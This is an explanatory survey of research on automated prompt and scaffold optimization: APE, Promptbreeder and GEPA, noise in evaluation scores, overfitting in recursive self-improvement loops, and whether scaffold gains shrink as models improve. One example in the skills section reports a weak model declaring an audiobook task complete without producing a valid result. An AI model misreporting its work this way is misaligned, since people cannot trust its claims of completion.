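Automated searches for better prompts and scaffolds usually find most of their improvement early, as the prompt search on MATH-500 did. Gains may then flatten because no prompt can get more out of the model, because the proposer has run out of new ideas, or because the scores are too noisy to show which prompt is better. A better search could overcome the last two, but not the first.

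### Three prompt optimizers

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, introduced an early optimizer called Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE. It works as follows:

1. Show a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs and ask what instruction would produce them.
2. Collect many such guesses, 50 by default.
3. Have the target model follow each instruction on a small sample of training examples, drop the low scorers and test the rest on more examples.
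4. Return the instruction with the highest score.

An iterative version then has a model write variations on the best instructions and scores those too, repeating this for as many rounds as the user wants.

On 24 simple language tasks, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, reached a typical accuracy of 81.0% with APE's instructions and 74.9% with instructions written by people. Raising the number of candidate instructions from 4 to 128 kept improving the result, but by less and less. Extra rounds of search raised the overall quality of the candidates, which seemed to level off after three rounds. Zhou and colleagues left these rounds out of APE's standard version because the best instruction usually stayed the same.

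An experiment with APE, an automated prompt optimizer, shows why later gains can be so small. Other researchers had found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised InstructGPT's score on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. APE then found a longer phrase that scored 82.0%. The first phrase added 61 points by making the model write out its reasoning, and the longer one probably added only 3.3 more because the model was already doing so.

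*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) attributes APE's diminishing returns to a loss of variety among its candidate prompts. Its optimizer keeps a population of prompts. It repeatedly draws two at random, scores both on 100 training questions and replaces the loser with a new prompt made by one of nine methods, also chosen at random. Some methods rework the winner, while one ignores it and asks the model for new hints about the problem. Each prompt also comes with an instruction for how to alter it, and the model rewrites these instructions during the search.

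With Google's PaLM 2-L, Promptbreeder's prompts scored 83.9% on GSM8K, while APE's scored 77.9%. On AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra questions, the scores were 62.2% and 45.7%. Variety probably helped, but Promptbreeder also applies two prompts in sequence to every question, which may account for part of its lead. Its best GSM8K prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION", so a prompt can work well without looking like useful advice.

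Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, got more information out of each trial. APE learns only how well an instruction scored, whereas GEPA has a model read the records and work out what went wrong. It can improve a system with several prompts, such as one for each search on HotpotQA. It measures its budget in rollouts, where one rollout is a complete run of the system on one task, with a score. The steps are:

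1. Split the training tasks into a feedback set and a validation set.
2. Choose a version of the system from the pool found so far and run it on a few feedback tasks. Record the model's reasoning, the tool results, the scores and any written comments from the grader, such as error messages.
3. Have a language model read the records, diagnose the failures and rewrite one of the prompts.
4. Run the new version on the same few tasks. If it does better than before, add it to the pool and score it on the validation set.
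5. Repeat until the rollouts run out, then return the version with the best validation average.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. Both started from Qwen3-8B. The table gives scores on held-out test questions.

| Test | Starting prompts | GRPO, 24,000 rollouts | GEPA | Rollouts GEPA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
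| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (keeping private details out of requests) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |

GEPA's scores rose steeply and then flattened. GEPA matched GRPO's best validation scores after 243 to 1,179 rollouts, depending on the test. On IFBench it found its best prompts after 678 rollouts, so the remaining four fifths of the budget brought no further gain.

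The comparison shows which method gains more from a small number of rollouts, but not which would score higher with many more. Other researchers train with GRPO for up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so it might have improved much more with longer training. GRPO also scored higher on AIME, where a model needs little besides good reasoning.

One rewritten prompt explains GEPA's largest gain, on HotpotQA. It tells the model to use the second search for whatever the first one missed instead of rephrasing the question. The improved scaffold in the *Blow Out* example made the same correction. Once a prompt contains that advice, further rewording helps much less.

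In step 2, GEPA finds the versions that hold the top score on each validation task, drops any that another version beats across the board, and picks at random from the rest, favouring those that lead on more tasks. A version that is mediocre overall but unusually good at a few tasks can therefore still contribute ideas to later ones, which would not happen if GEPA always built on the version with the best average.

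Agrawal and colleagues tested this on four of the tasks with everything else unchanged. Always building on the best version gained 6.05 points on average, keeping the four best gained 5.11, and GEPA's method gained 12.44. In one run they illustrate, the search that always used the best version stalled after its first improvement and spent the rest of its budget trying to refine it. The same model could reach a plateau about twice as high, so this one was clearly not the model's limit.

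### Little left to gain

An optimizer can add little to a score that is already near the maximum. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) compared successive versions of prompts from three optimizers on eleven tests. On two sets of arithmetic word problems, the models averaged 97% before any optimization. An edit could add at most 3 points but could remove many more, and most of the kinds of edit they examined were associated with lower scores. The same edits might still help on harder problems. Stronger models reach this limit sooner.

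Gains can also stop while many errors remain. *SkillForge* (2026) describes a loop that revises the written skills of a technical-support agent for cloud services. Errors in tool use and tone kept falling with each revision, but knowledge errors fell after the first revision and not after the second. One reason was that human support staff had given contradictory replies to similar requests, so the records did not always contain a consistent answer to learn from. More rounds with the same records cannot fix this, but a new source of information might. The limit was therefore in the information available to the optimizer, and not necessarily in the model.

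### Wordings that make little difference

An edit can also help on some questions and hurt on others. In Gong and Wen's data, instructions to monitor one's own reasoning were associated with a gain of 6.2 points on tasks that require following a sequence of steps, but a loss of about 2 points on commonsense questions. Only two of their 60 such comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests: the 6.2-point gain, and a 6.0-point loss on the same tasks when edits added irrelevant material. Even these are only correlations, because optimizers tend to add certain instructions after a prompt has done badly.

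Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, worked out when differences between prompts are large enough for an optimizer to use. Suppose it tries N prompts on one question and samples M answers with each. Prompt n gives a correct answer with probability p<sub>n</sub>, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities. The expected variance of the N observed scores is

((N − 1)/N²) × Σ p<sub>n</sub>(1 − p<sub>n</sub>)/M + (1/N) × Σ (p<sub>n</sub> − p̄)².

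The first term comes from randomness in sampling the answers and shrinks as M grows. The second comes from real differences between the prompts, which are all an optimizer can exploit.

Gao and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in Qwen3-4B's scores came from real differences between prompts and how much came from luck, using 16 prompts and 128 answers per prompt and question. On IFBench, the real differences were much larger than luck, since a prompt can easily make a model more careful about instructions. On AIME, luck was larger. Suppose one prompt gives the model a 51% chance of solving each of 30 AIME problems and another gives it 49%. With one answer per problem, each score has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the better prompt scores higher in only about 56% of comparisons, counting ties as half.

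An optimizer that trains a second model to write prompts improved steadily on IFBench but stayed flat on AIME, and GEPA showed the same pattern in the same study. Agrawal and colleagues had earlier reported AIME gains from GEPA of about 5 points with Qwen3-8B and 10 with GPT-4.1 Mini, so the result depends on the model as well as the benchmark.

Adding training questions made the problem worse. Different AIME questions favoured different prompts, so when Gao and colleagues averaged over more questions, the prompts' true scores moved closer together. They therefore trained on only the two questions out of 30 on which the prompts differed most. The resulting prompt beat both GEPA's and the one from the full set, and it also helped on other reasoning tests and with a larger Qwen model. The curve on AIME was therefore flat partly because the search had missed better prompts. However, finding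 the right two questions takes a lot of computation, 16 × 30 × 128 = 61,440 answers with the settings used in their variance measurements.

Optimizers may also be learning less from their training questions than they appear to. Some use "textual gradients", in which a language model criticizes an answer, turns that into criticism of the prompt and then rewrites the prompt. The name compares this to gradient descent, which trains a neural network by calculating how a small change to each weight would affect its errors. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the comparison by giving the optimizer wrong answer keys. If the criticism worked like a gradient, the wrong answers should have made the prompt worse.

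Optimizing prompts against a wrong answer key usually did no harm. Melcer and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operations, and found no significant loss on any of them. They think optimizers mostly add general advice, such as to reason step by step, avoid answering "unknown", or keep answers within the length limit. An optimizer can give that advice even when the answer key is wrong. There is only so much of it to give, which would explain why gains flatten after a few rounds.

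The experiment could have missed smaller effects. It ran each of the simpler methods 30 times but ran each method that checked new prompts on validation questions only five times, too few to detect even most large effects. Leaving out the answer key did lower scores on the logic puzzles. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning brought no significant gain on any of the three tests. Asking a model to improve the prompt, with no training questions, helped on two of them.

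If all the wordings a search can reach work about equally well, a better search will not help, and further gains have to come from other parts of the scaffold, such as tools or retrieved information. But an optimizer's failure to find a better wording is weak evidence that none exists, as the two AIME problems show.

### Noise in the scores

A search can appear to improve a prompt when nothing has changed. Suppose an optimizer tries 20 prompts that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each on 100 questions. The standard deviation of each score is

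√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 4.6 points.

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so the best prompt will score about 70 + 1.87 × 4.6 ≈ 78.6%. On new questions it will score about 70% again. The apparent gain depends on how many prompts the optimizer tries:

| Prompts tried | Expected best score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70% |
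| 5 | 75.3% | 70% |
| 10 | 77.1% | 70% |
| 20 | 78.6% | 70% |
| 40 | 79.9% | 70% |
| 80 | 81.1% | 70% |

The best score rises quickly and then flattens, just as it does in a real search, although no prompt is better than any other.

Noise can also stop a search that would otherwise succeed. If the optimizer keeps 78.6% as the score to beat, and the proposer then writes a prompt with a true accuracy of 73%, the new prompt will beat that score only about one time in ten. The search will probably reject a real gain of 3 points and keep a prompt that scored higher by luck.

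The calculation assumes that the model has an independent 70% chance of answering each question correctly. In practice, a model gets some questions right with almost any prompt. If half of the 100 questions are that easy and the model has a 40% chance on each of the others, the average is still 70%, but the best of 20 prompts will score about 76.5%. Similar prompts also tend to make similar mistakes, so 20 of them count as fewer than 20 independent draws. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) notes that reusing a benchmark often causes less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

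Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how much of the gain from prompt optimization disappears on new questions. They had GPT-5 revise prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini over at most three rounds, and kept the version with the best validation score. Over 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, scores rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on held-out tests. Twelve runs improved the validation score, but three of those lowered the test score.

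The validation sets had only 14 to 32 questions, so a single answer could move a score by up to 7 points. On a legal task of deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini gained 20 points on the validation set but only 2 on the test set, where it corrected seven answers and got six previously correct ones wrong. From the second round on, GPT-5 also read the validation questions and the model's answers to them, so some of the lost gain may have come from fitting the prompt to those questions, and not only from luck.

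Noise in evaluation scores doesn't reflect the limits of the model, and spending more on evaluation removes most of it. An optimizer can score prompts on more questions, or retest the current best on new ones to correct a lucky score. It can also require a larger improvement before it accepts a change. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* describes a method called the Ladder, which reports a new score only when it is significantly better than the last one reported.

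### Proposers that return to the same ideas

Most proposers are language models, which tend to return to the same ideas. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) tested three of them on improving an agent that operates software from screenshots. In each round, the proposer chose one of 40 named edits and could see which edits earlier tests had rejected. It repeated a rejected edit in 28% to 63% of the valid rounds.

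The same models were much better at avoiding rejected edits that somebody else had picked. In their own searches, they had already judged the rejected edits promising, and one failed test may not have changed that judgement. Retrying an idea is sometimes reasonable when scores are noisy, but a search with few rounds should not use half of them on repeats, which a few lines of code could block.

A harder problem is that a proposer may never produce the best idea. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) had language models adjust the settings of machine-learning programs, and the first round gave most of the total improvement on every task. One task was to tune a program that makes predictions from decision trees. Every agent ended with conventional settings, including trees five to seven levels deep, while a standard numerical optimizer chose eight levels and an unusual combination of other settings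 that no agent tried.

A proposer model from a different company stopped at about the same score, 0.931, and the paper concludes that the task sets the ceiling. That may be right, but two models that had learned the same conventional advice would also stop at about the same score. The paper also found that the rule for accepting a change hardly mattered, whereas GEPA doubled its gain by changing which version it built on. Prompts vary in far more ways than a handful of numerical settings, so developing several versions in parallel may help more with prompts.

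More variety does not always produce new ideas. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) traces plateaus to a single principle that worked early and then dominated every later solution. Its tests covered molecule design, network monitoring and code for graphics processors. Raising the randomness or using several models made the candidates more varied, but the same principle still dominated those that survived. If prompt searches behave similarly, a population of differently worded prompts, such as Promptbreeder's, may share one underlying idea.

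### When the search can change the whole scaffold

Optimizers that can edit tools and control flow can try more kinds of changes than those limited to wording, but their gains flatten too. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) ran 105 searches on five benchmarks. In each search, a coding agent could change any part of another agent's program and had a budget of eight full evaluations. The best setups gained 8% to 9% on average across three benchmarks that depend on tools: GAIA, a customer-service test called TAU-Bench Retail, and SimpleQA, which consists of factual questions. They gained almost nothing on MATH and on GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions.

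On the tool-use benchmarks, the best of the eight versions usually appeared in the first half of the search. If the scores had differed only by chance, it would have been just as likely to appear in the second half, so the early gains were probably real and the later edits did not add to them.

Ursekar and colleagues suggest that coding agents can improve a model's tools but not the reasoning it does in a single call. But the agents almost always changed the prompt first and rarely tried a new structure, so the plateau on MATH may be a limit of prompts and not of scaffolds in general. The information available to the coding agent also mattered. Claude Code gained 8% on average with VeRO's tools for reading past runs and comparing versions, but only 3% without them.

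Some searches are recursive, with each round starting from the scaffold the last one produced. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), the term "recursive self-improvement" goes back to speculation about machines that rewrite themselves, but software researchers now also use it for loops that improve a scaffold while the model stays frozen.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports a test designed to make an automated optimization loop overfit. The loop changed how DeepSeek-V4-Flash selected paragraphs and used its memory on HotpotQA questions, and it accepted any change that raised the score on the same 20 questions it used to find improvements. Over five runs, the average gain on those 20 questions reached 24.44 points. On 100 test questions, the gain peaked at 5.06 points after the first round and had become a loss of 2.15 points by the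 tenth.

Careful selection can avoid this. The restricted search in *RRSI* gained up to 6.0 points on its own tasks and kept most of that gain on other tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that gains carried over to benchmarks outside the search, including weather forecasting and physics simulation, which were unlike any of the tasks used in the search. Among the strongest versions, the latest was not always the best on every test.

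Gains from automated prompt and scaffold optimization must flatten eventually, because a score cannot exceed 100%. This limit also applies when the weights change, and we can't use it to predict how high scores will rise before they flatten.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that the height of the plateau depends on whether the set of possible edits is fixed or growing. An optimizer that can only reword a prompt has a nearly fixed set, and its gains run out predictably. An agent that writes its own tools, as GPT-5.6 Terra did in the visual games, can use them to build others, so each edit may make further edits possible. The paper assumes, plausibly, that frozen weights set an ultimate ceiling, but it warns that this doesn't prove a search will level off soon.

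## Whether scaffold gains shrink as models improve

People who expect better models to make scaffolds unnecessary predict that a scaffold search will level off after a large gain with one model and after almost none with a stronger one. Testing this requires doing the same scaffold work on models of different strength and comparing the gains. Several groups did so in 2026, though they mostly compared weak and strong models available at the same time rather than successive generations of one model.

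Step-by-step prompting added 61 points to InstructGPT's score on arithmetic word problems in 2022, but it adds little to today's reasoning models, which write out their steps without being told. The total gain from scaffolding can stay large even when one technique becomes useless, because engineers find others.

### Strong models that gained little

Lin and colleagues compared six models on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (500 requests that each need three to six calls to online services) and SkillsBench (86 tasks from 11 fields). Each model worked through its tasks in batches, and after every batch a proposer read the records and revised the scaffold, mainly by writing skills. They repeated this with each of three proposers and counted the best result as the model's gain. The table gives each model's score in percent under the starting scaffold, followed by its best score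 under a revised one.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 → 8.0 | 3.6 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 → 40.0 | 25.0 → 29.3 | 4.7 → 5.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 → 42.0 | 28.0 → 35.0 | 0.0 → 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 → 68.4 | 42.4 → 46.0 | 5.8 → 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 → 76.0 | 54.0 → 57.2 | 24.4 → 27.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 → 76.8 | 61.0 → 64.6 | 25.6 → 31.4 |

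On SWE-bench Verified, the middle models gained by far the most. Qwen3-235B nearly doubled its score, while the strongest and weakest models each gained less than 5 points. The pattern was weaker on MCP-Atlas, and there was no clear pattern on SkillsBench, where Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B had similar starting scores but Haiku gained 15.1 points and Qwen3-235B gained 1.1, the equivalent of one task.

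The strong models may not have gained anything on SWE-bench Verified. Scores can differ by several points between runs of an unchanged setup, and picking the best of three results favours lucky runs. With Haiku 4.5, two of the three proposers' scaffolds scored slightly below the starting one. But chance cannot explain why the gain fell from 19.3 points for Qwen3-235B to under 3 for the Claude models.

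An older model gained much more on the same benchmark. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an estimate by Pimpale and colleagues that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot. Opus 4.6 already solved 74.2% with the simple scaffold. The two studies varied different things, but they suggest that newer models need much less help with bug reports of this kind.

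### Weak models that gained little

Qwen3-32B failed on 96% of the bug reports, so a lack of room to improve can't explain its small gain. Lin and colleagues looked for the reason on SkillsBench, where the scaffold adds a skill's instructions to the prompt only if the model asks for them. Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of its attempts and followed the instructions in 14% of those. Opus 4.6 loaded one in 96% of its attempts and followed the instructions in 76% of those. Multiplying the two rates shows that Qwen3-32B both loaded and followed a skill in about 4% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in about 73%.

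Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether the models followed the instructions, without seeing their names. It also rated how closely each attempt kept to the skill at different stages, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weak model, Qwen3-32B, had a score of 0.52 just after loading the skill and 0.13 at the end, while Opus 4.6's score went from 0.89 to 0.80.

Two attempts by Qwen3-32B show how this happens. In one, the model picked the right skill but combined its request for the skill with its analysis and plan. The scaffold accepted only requests that stood alone, so the skill's text never reached the model. In the other, a skill for making an audiobook listed several ways of producing speech, to be tried in order. The first failed because a file was missing. The model declared the task complete without trying the others or producing a valid result.

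A few lines of code that accepted the bundled request could have fixed the first failure. But the proposers in this study could not edit the tools, so they mostly helped by writing advice, and a model that doesn't follow advice gains little from it. Weak models might gain more from code that works whatever the model does. The loading and following rates also don't explain the middle models' gains well. GPT-OSS-120B loaded skills less than half as often as Qwen3-235B but gained more on SkillsBench.

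### Gains that fell to zero, and gains that only got smaller

In *Task-CoEvolve* (Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki, 2026), a search for better scaffolds raised the scores of two models but not of the third and strongest. For each model, the search proposed ten scaffolds and ran each once on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from 34.8% to 42.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna from 52.8% to 62.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash started at 70.8%, and its best new scaffold also scored 70.8%. The other nine scored between 64.0% and 69.7%.

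Miyai and colleagues conclude that stronger models need less scaffolding and leave less room for a search to improve. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-5.6 Luna started well ahead of the Qwen model and gained more, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash still failed 26 tasks, so it had room to improve. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting score came from a single run, and a lucky run could hide a real gain of a few points. Ten scaffolds are also a small sample of what a search might find.

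They left DeepSeek-V4-Flash out of their main experiments and used the two models with more to gain. That is sensible for comparing search methods. But if other researchers choose models the same way, published gains overstate what users of the strongest models can expect.

*StarHarness* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found that gains shrank with a stronger model but remained large. The researchers searched for scaffolds for three kinds of office work, using GPT-5.4 both to do the work and to propose scaffolds, and then gave the finished scaffolds to other models without searching again. ITBench tests whether a model can find the cause of a failure in a computer system, EnterpriseOps-Gym consists of requests to an IT help desk, and AutomationBench covers finance work across simulated business applications. The table shows scores in percent before and after.

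| Model | ITBench | EnterpriseOps-Gym | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (ITBench) or Qwen3.6-27B (others) | 25.6 → 70.0 | 18.2 → 38.8 | 48.2 → 75.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1 → 79.4 | 13.6 → 31.1 | 29.6 → 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0 → 75.0 | 23.3 → 43.7 | 57.1 → 83.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.8 → 78.7 | 37.8 → 48.5 | 59.6 → 84.9 |

GPT-5.5 gained the fewest points on all three benchmarks, but still gained 27.9, 10.7 and 25.3. On AutomationBench, its gain was less than a point below GPT-5.4's. The search had corrected GPT-5.4's mistakes, so a search run with GPT-5.5 might have helped GPT-5.5 more. These scores include the tasks used in the search, but GPT-5.4 also gained 31.7, 15.1 and 29.3 points on held-out tasks.

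Many of the accepted changes dealt with facts about the workplace that a stronger model would not know either. The help-desk server rejected some requests that contained empty fields, so the new scaffold removed those fields before sending requests. For the finance tasks, the scaffold included an instruction to count relative dates from the simulated clock, along with calculators for dates and sums. A stronger model may recover faster from a rejected request, but it still has to discover the server's rules.

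The size of these gains depends heavily on the starting scaffold. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the improved scaffold scored 43.7%, about 20 points above the default scaffold (23.3%) but only 2 points above Codex (41.7%). Codex already cleaned up the tool descriptions, which reduced invalid requests.

### How a nearly full score can imitate shrinkage

Points gained are a poor way to compare models that start at different levels, because a model that scores 90% cannot gain more than 10. Suppose that a scaffold removes a fixed share *f* of a model's failures. A model with a starting score *s* then gains

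f × (1 − s),

so the gain falls as the model improves, even though the scaffold is just as good at preventing failures.

Another common measure uses the odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A scaffold that doubles the odds takes a model from 1 success per 4 failures (20%) to 2 successes per 4 failures (33%). The table shows each kind of constant improvement in points.

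| Starting score | Gain if the scaffold removes 30% of failures | Gain if it doubles the odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.5 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 8.9 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 2.4 |

In the last column, the middle models gain the most, although the scaffold helps every model equally by this measure. Some of the pattern that Lin and colleagues found could therefore be arithmetic. Their results look different when restated in these two ways:

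| Model | SWE-bench Verified: failures removed | Odds multiplied by | MCP-Atlas: failures removed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 2.3 | 1% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 2.6 | 6% | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21% | 2.0 | 10% | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 1.1 | 6% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 1.2 | 7% | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 1.2 | 9% | 1.2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the strong models still gained much less than the middle ones by either measure, so that difference is probably real. The weakest model's result is less clear, because its odds of success rose about as much as the middle models' when it went from 18 solved tasks to 40. The pattern mostly disappears on MCP-Atlas, where scaffolding removed nearly as large a share of Opus 4.6's failures as of GPT-OSS-120B's.

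An extreme case is *SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026), in which a coding agent improved the skills of several OpenAI models. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 nano gained 47.0 percentage points, GPT-5.4 mini 17.7, GPT-5.4 11.9 and GPT-5.5 9.9. The gains in points shrank as the models got stronger, but the improved skills removed all of the three stronger models' failures, bringing them to 100%, and only about 72% of nano's.

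The choice of measure can reverse a study's conclusion. *HarnessX* (2026) covers scaffold searches for three models on five benchmarks and reports that gains were largest where starting scores were lowest. Averaged over the benchmarks, Qwen3.5-9B gained 18.7 points, GPT-5.4 gained 14.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 10.6. But the average share of failures removed was largest for Sonnet 4.6, at 49%, compared with 45% for GPT-5.4 and 35% for Qwen3.5-9B. All these gains are probably too high, because they compare the starting score with the score from the best round of each search, on the same tasks that the search used.

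The share of failures removed has its own weaknesses. If a model fails only two tasks, one lucky success removes half its failures. Faulty tasks make the share too low. If a tenth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, the share for Opus 4.6 would be about 16% of its avoidable failures, instead of 10% of all its failures. The failures that remain at a high score are also usually the hardest, so removing a tenth of them may take a better scaffold than removing a tenth of a weak model's failures.

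A benchmark can become much less useful for comparing scaffolds long before scores reach 100%. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 34 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with both of the starting scaffolds used by Miyai and colleagues and failed 32 with both, so only the other 23 tasks could show which scaffold was better. As models improve, they solve more tasks with every scaffold, and real differences between scaffolds become harder to detect.

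### Strong models that gained as much or more

On benchmarks with more room for improvement, strong models often gained as much as weak ones or more. The table shows scores in percent on three other tests, before and after the skill search by Shen and colleagues.

| Model | Mathematics (LiveMath) | Spreadsheet tasks | Question answering (OfficeQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.4 → 55.7 | 29.9 → 66.2 | 10.8 → 15.5 |
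| GPT-5.4 mini | 34.9 → 63.2 | 28.2 → 73.3 | 23.0 → 30.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2 → 66.0 | 39.9 → 79.4 | 29.7 → 45.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.6 → 73.6 | 37.4 → 79.7 | 33.2 → 76.2 |

Of the four models, GPT-5.5 gained the most on mathematics and on OfficeQA, where it gained 43.0 points and nano gained 4.7. GPT-5.5 started below GPT-5.4 on mathematics and spreadsheets, which suggests that the starting skills suited it badly. A low starting score can therefore come from a poor match between model and scaffold, not only from a weak model.

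Shen and colleagues then let the coding agent change the rest of the scaffold for the spreadsheet tasks. Together with the improved skills, this brought the four models to 77.6%, 82.6%, 85.1% and 85.8%. The total gains were 47.7, 54.4, 45.2 and 48.4 points, with no sign of shrinkage. Even GPT-5.5, like GPT-5.4 nano, sometimes repeated the same reasoning after a tool failed, so the new scaffold detected this and retried with less reasoning. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini mostly needed to see more of the spreadsheet and check their final answers.

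A gain of zero may also reflect the search method. In *HarnessX*, GPT-5.4 gained nothing on 103 GAIA tasks, because changes that helped with some tasks hurt others. When the search kept several scaffolds and sent each task to the one with the best record on it, the score rose from 73.8% to 87.4%. Some of that gain may come from fitting to these particular tasks, since the system chose each task's scaffold using earlier results on the same task. Even so, a failed search, like the one with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is weak evidence that a strong model has nothing to gain from scaffolding.

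### Three scaffolds on five models

Starace directly tested the prediction that stronger models are less sensitive to their scaffold, and published it before collecting the data. The test used 53 easier and 86 harder GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. It compared ReAct, the plain loop that METR also used, with two more structured scaffolds. In one, a planner splits up the task, an actor carries out the parts and a rater reviews the progress. In the other, the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

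An error in Anthropic's interface spoiled some runs of the Claude models, so Starace reported results with and without those runs. For each model, the table shows the gap in points between the best and worst of the three scaffolds.

| Model | Easier questions, spoiled runs left out | Harder questions, spoiled runs counted as failures | Harder questions, spoiled runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
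| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the gap between ReAct and the best structured scaffold shrank as the Claude models got stronger, as Starace had predicted. On the harder questions, with the spoiled runs left out, the strongest Claude model had the largest gap, scoring 56% under ReAct and 84% under the structured scaffold. But GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points on the same questions, so the size varies by company as well as by model strength. The planner, actor and rater clearly helped all three Claude models on the harder questions, but gave Gemini and GPT-5.5 no gain that Starace could distinguish from chance.

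The 28-point figure is probably too high. It excludes the spoiled runs, which came mostly from the structured scaffolds and were caused by an error in fetching web pages. If the questions that needed web pages were harder than average, excluding those runs made the structured scaffolds look better. When Starace kept only questions that every combination of model and scaffold had completed at least once, the gaps were close to those found by counting the spoiled runs as failures, which gave a 14-point gap for Opus 4.7.

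The tools also differed, since ReAct had a web browser while the two structured scaffolds both had a search tool and a text editor. The structured scaffolds helped Opus 4.7 by similar amounts, so a good part of their lead over ReAct may come from the tools. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than it would normally be.

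A gap between two scaffolds can come from one hurting the model as well as from the other helping it. On the easier questions, Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% when it wrote a full plan first, so its large gap there comes partly from a scaffold that suited it badly. Gundlach and colleagues found that one change of scaffold on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard helped some models and hurt others. These results support Starace's conclusion that we can't assume the gap will shrink with every new model, though they don't show that it stays the same size.

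Comparisons of finished products generally show smaller differences. METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds, and Liu and Han found that most coding scaffolds scored about the same. But Opus 4.5 did far better under Letta Code than under Claude Code on a test that depended on memory. With a strong model, the choice of scaffold seems to make little difference unless one scaffold lacks something the task needs, such as a good memory.

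METR's results for different models also depend on how much work went into each model's scaffold. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the others. If evaluators put more work into scaffolds for the newest models, some of the apparent improvement between generations comes from the scaffolds.

### Accuracy and cost

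A scaffold that no longer raises a strong model's score may still make its work much cheaper. The scaffolds found by Esakkiraja and colleagues cut GPT-5.4's estimated cost per task by 17% on ITBench, 29% on AutomationBench and 53% on EnterpriseOps-Gym. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the average number of turns per task fell from 18.1 to 9.9. Scores also rose, but a scaffold that reduces rejected requests would save money even for a model that eventually solved every task.

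In Starace's tests, ReAct averaged 22.0 tool calls per attempt on the harder questions across the five models, and the scaffold that planned first averaged 6.4. Attempts averaged 151 seconds with ReAct and 93 seconds with planning. The cost per correct answer ranged from $0.23, for Gemini with planning, to $1.20, for Sonnet 4.6 with the planner, actor and rater. Excluding spoiled runs lowers the Sonnet figure to $0.97. Starace calculated these costs from token counts, so they are estimates of what a customer would pay.

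A stronger model can cost less to use on the same scaffold, even if its price per token is higher. On the easier questions under ReAct, Opus 4.7 cost $0.24 per correct answer and Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.44. Opus has the higher price per token, but Sonnet used more tokens and got fewer answers right. People who use the stronger model may therefore have less to gain from a scaffold that saves tokens.

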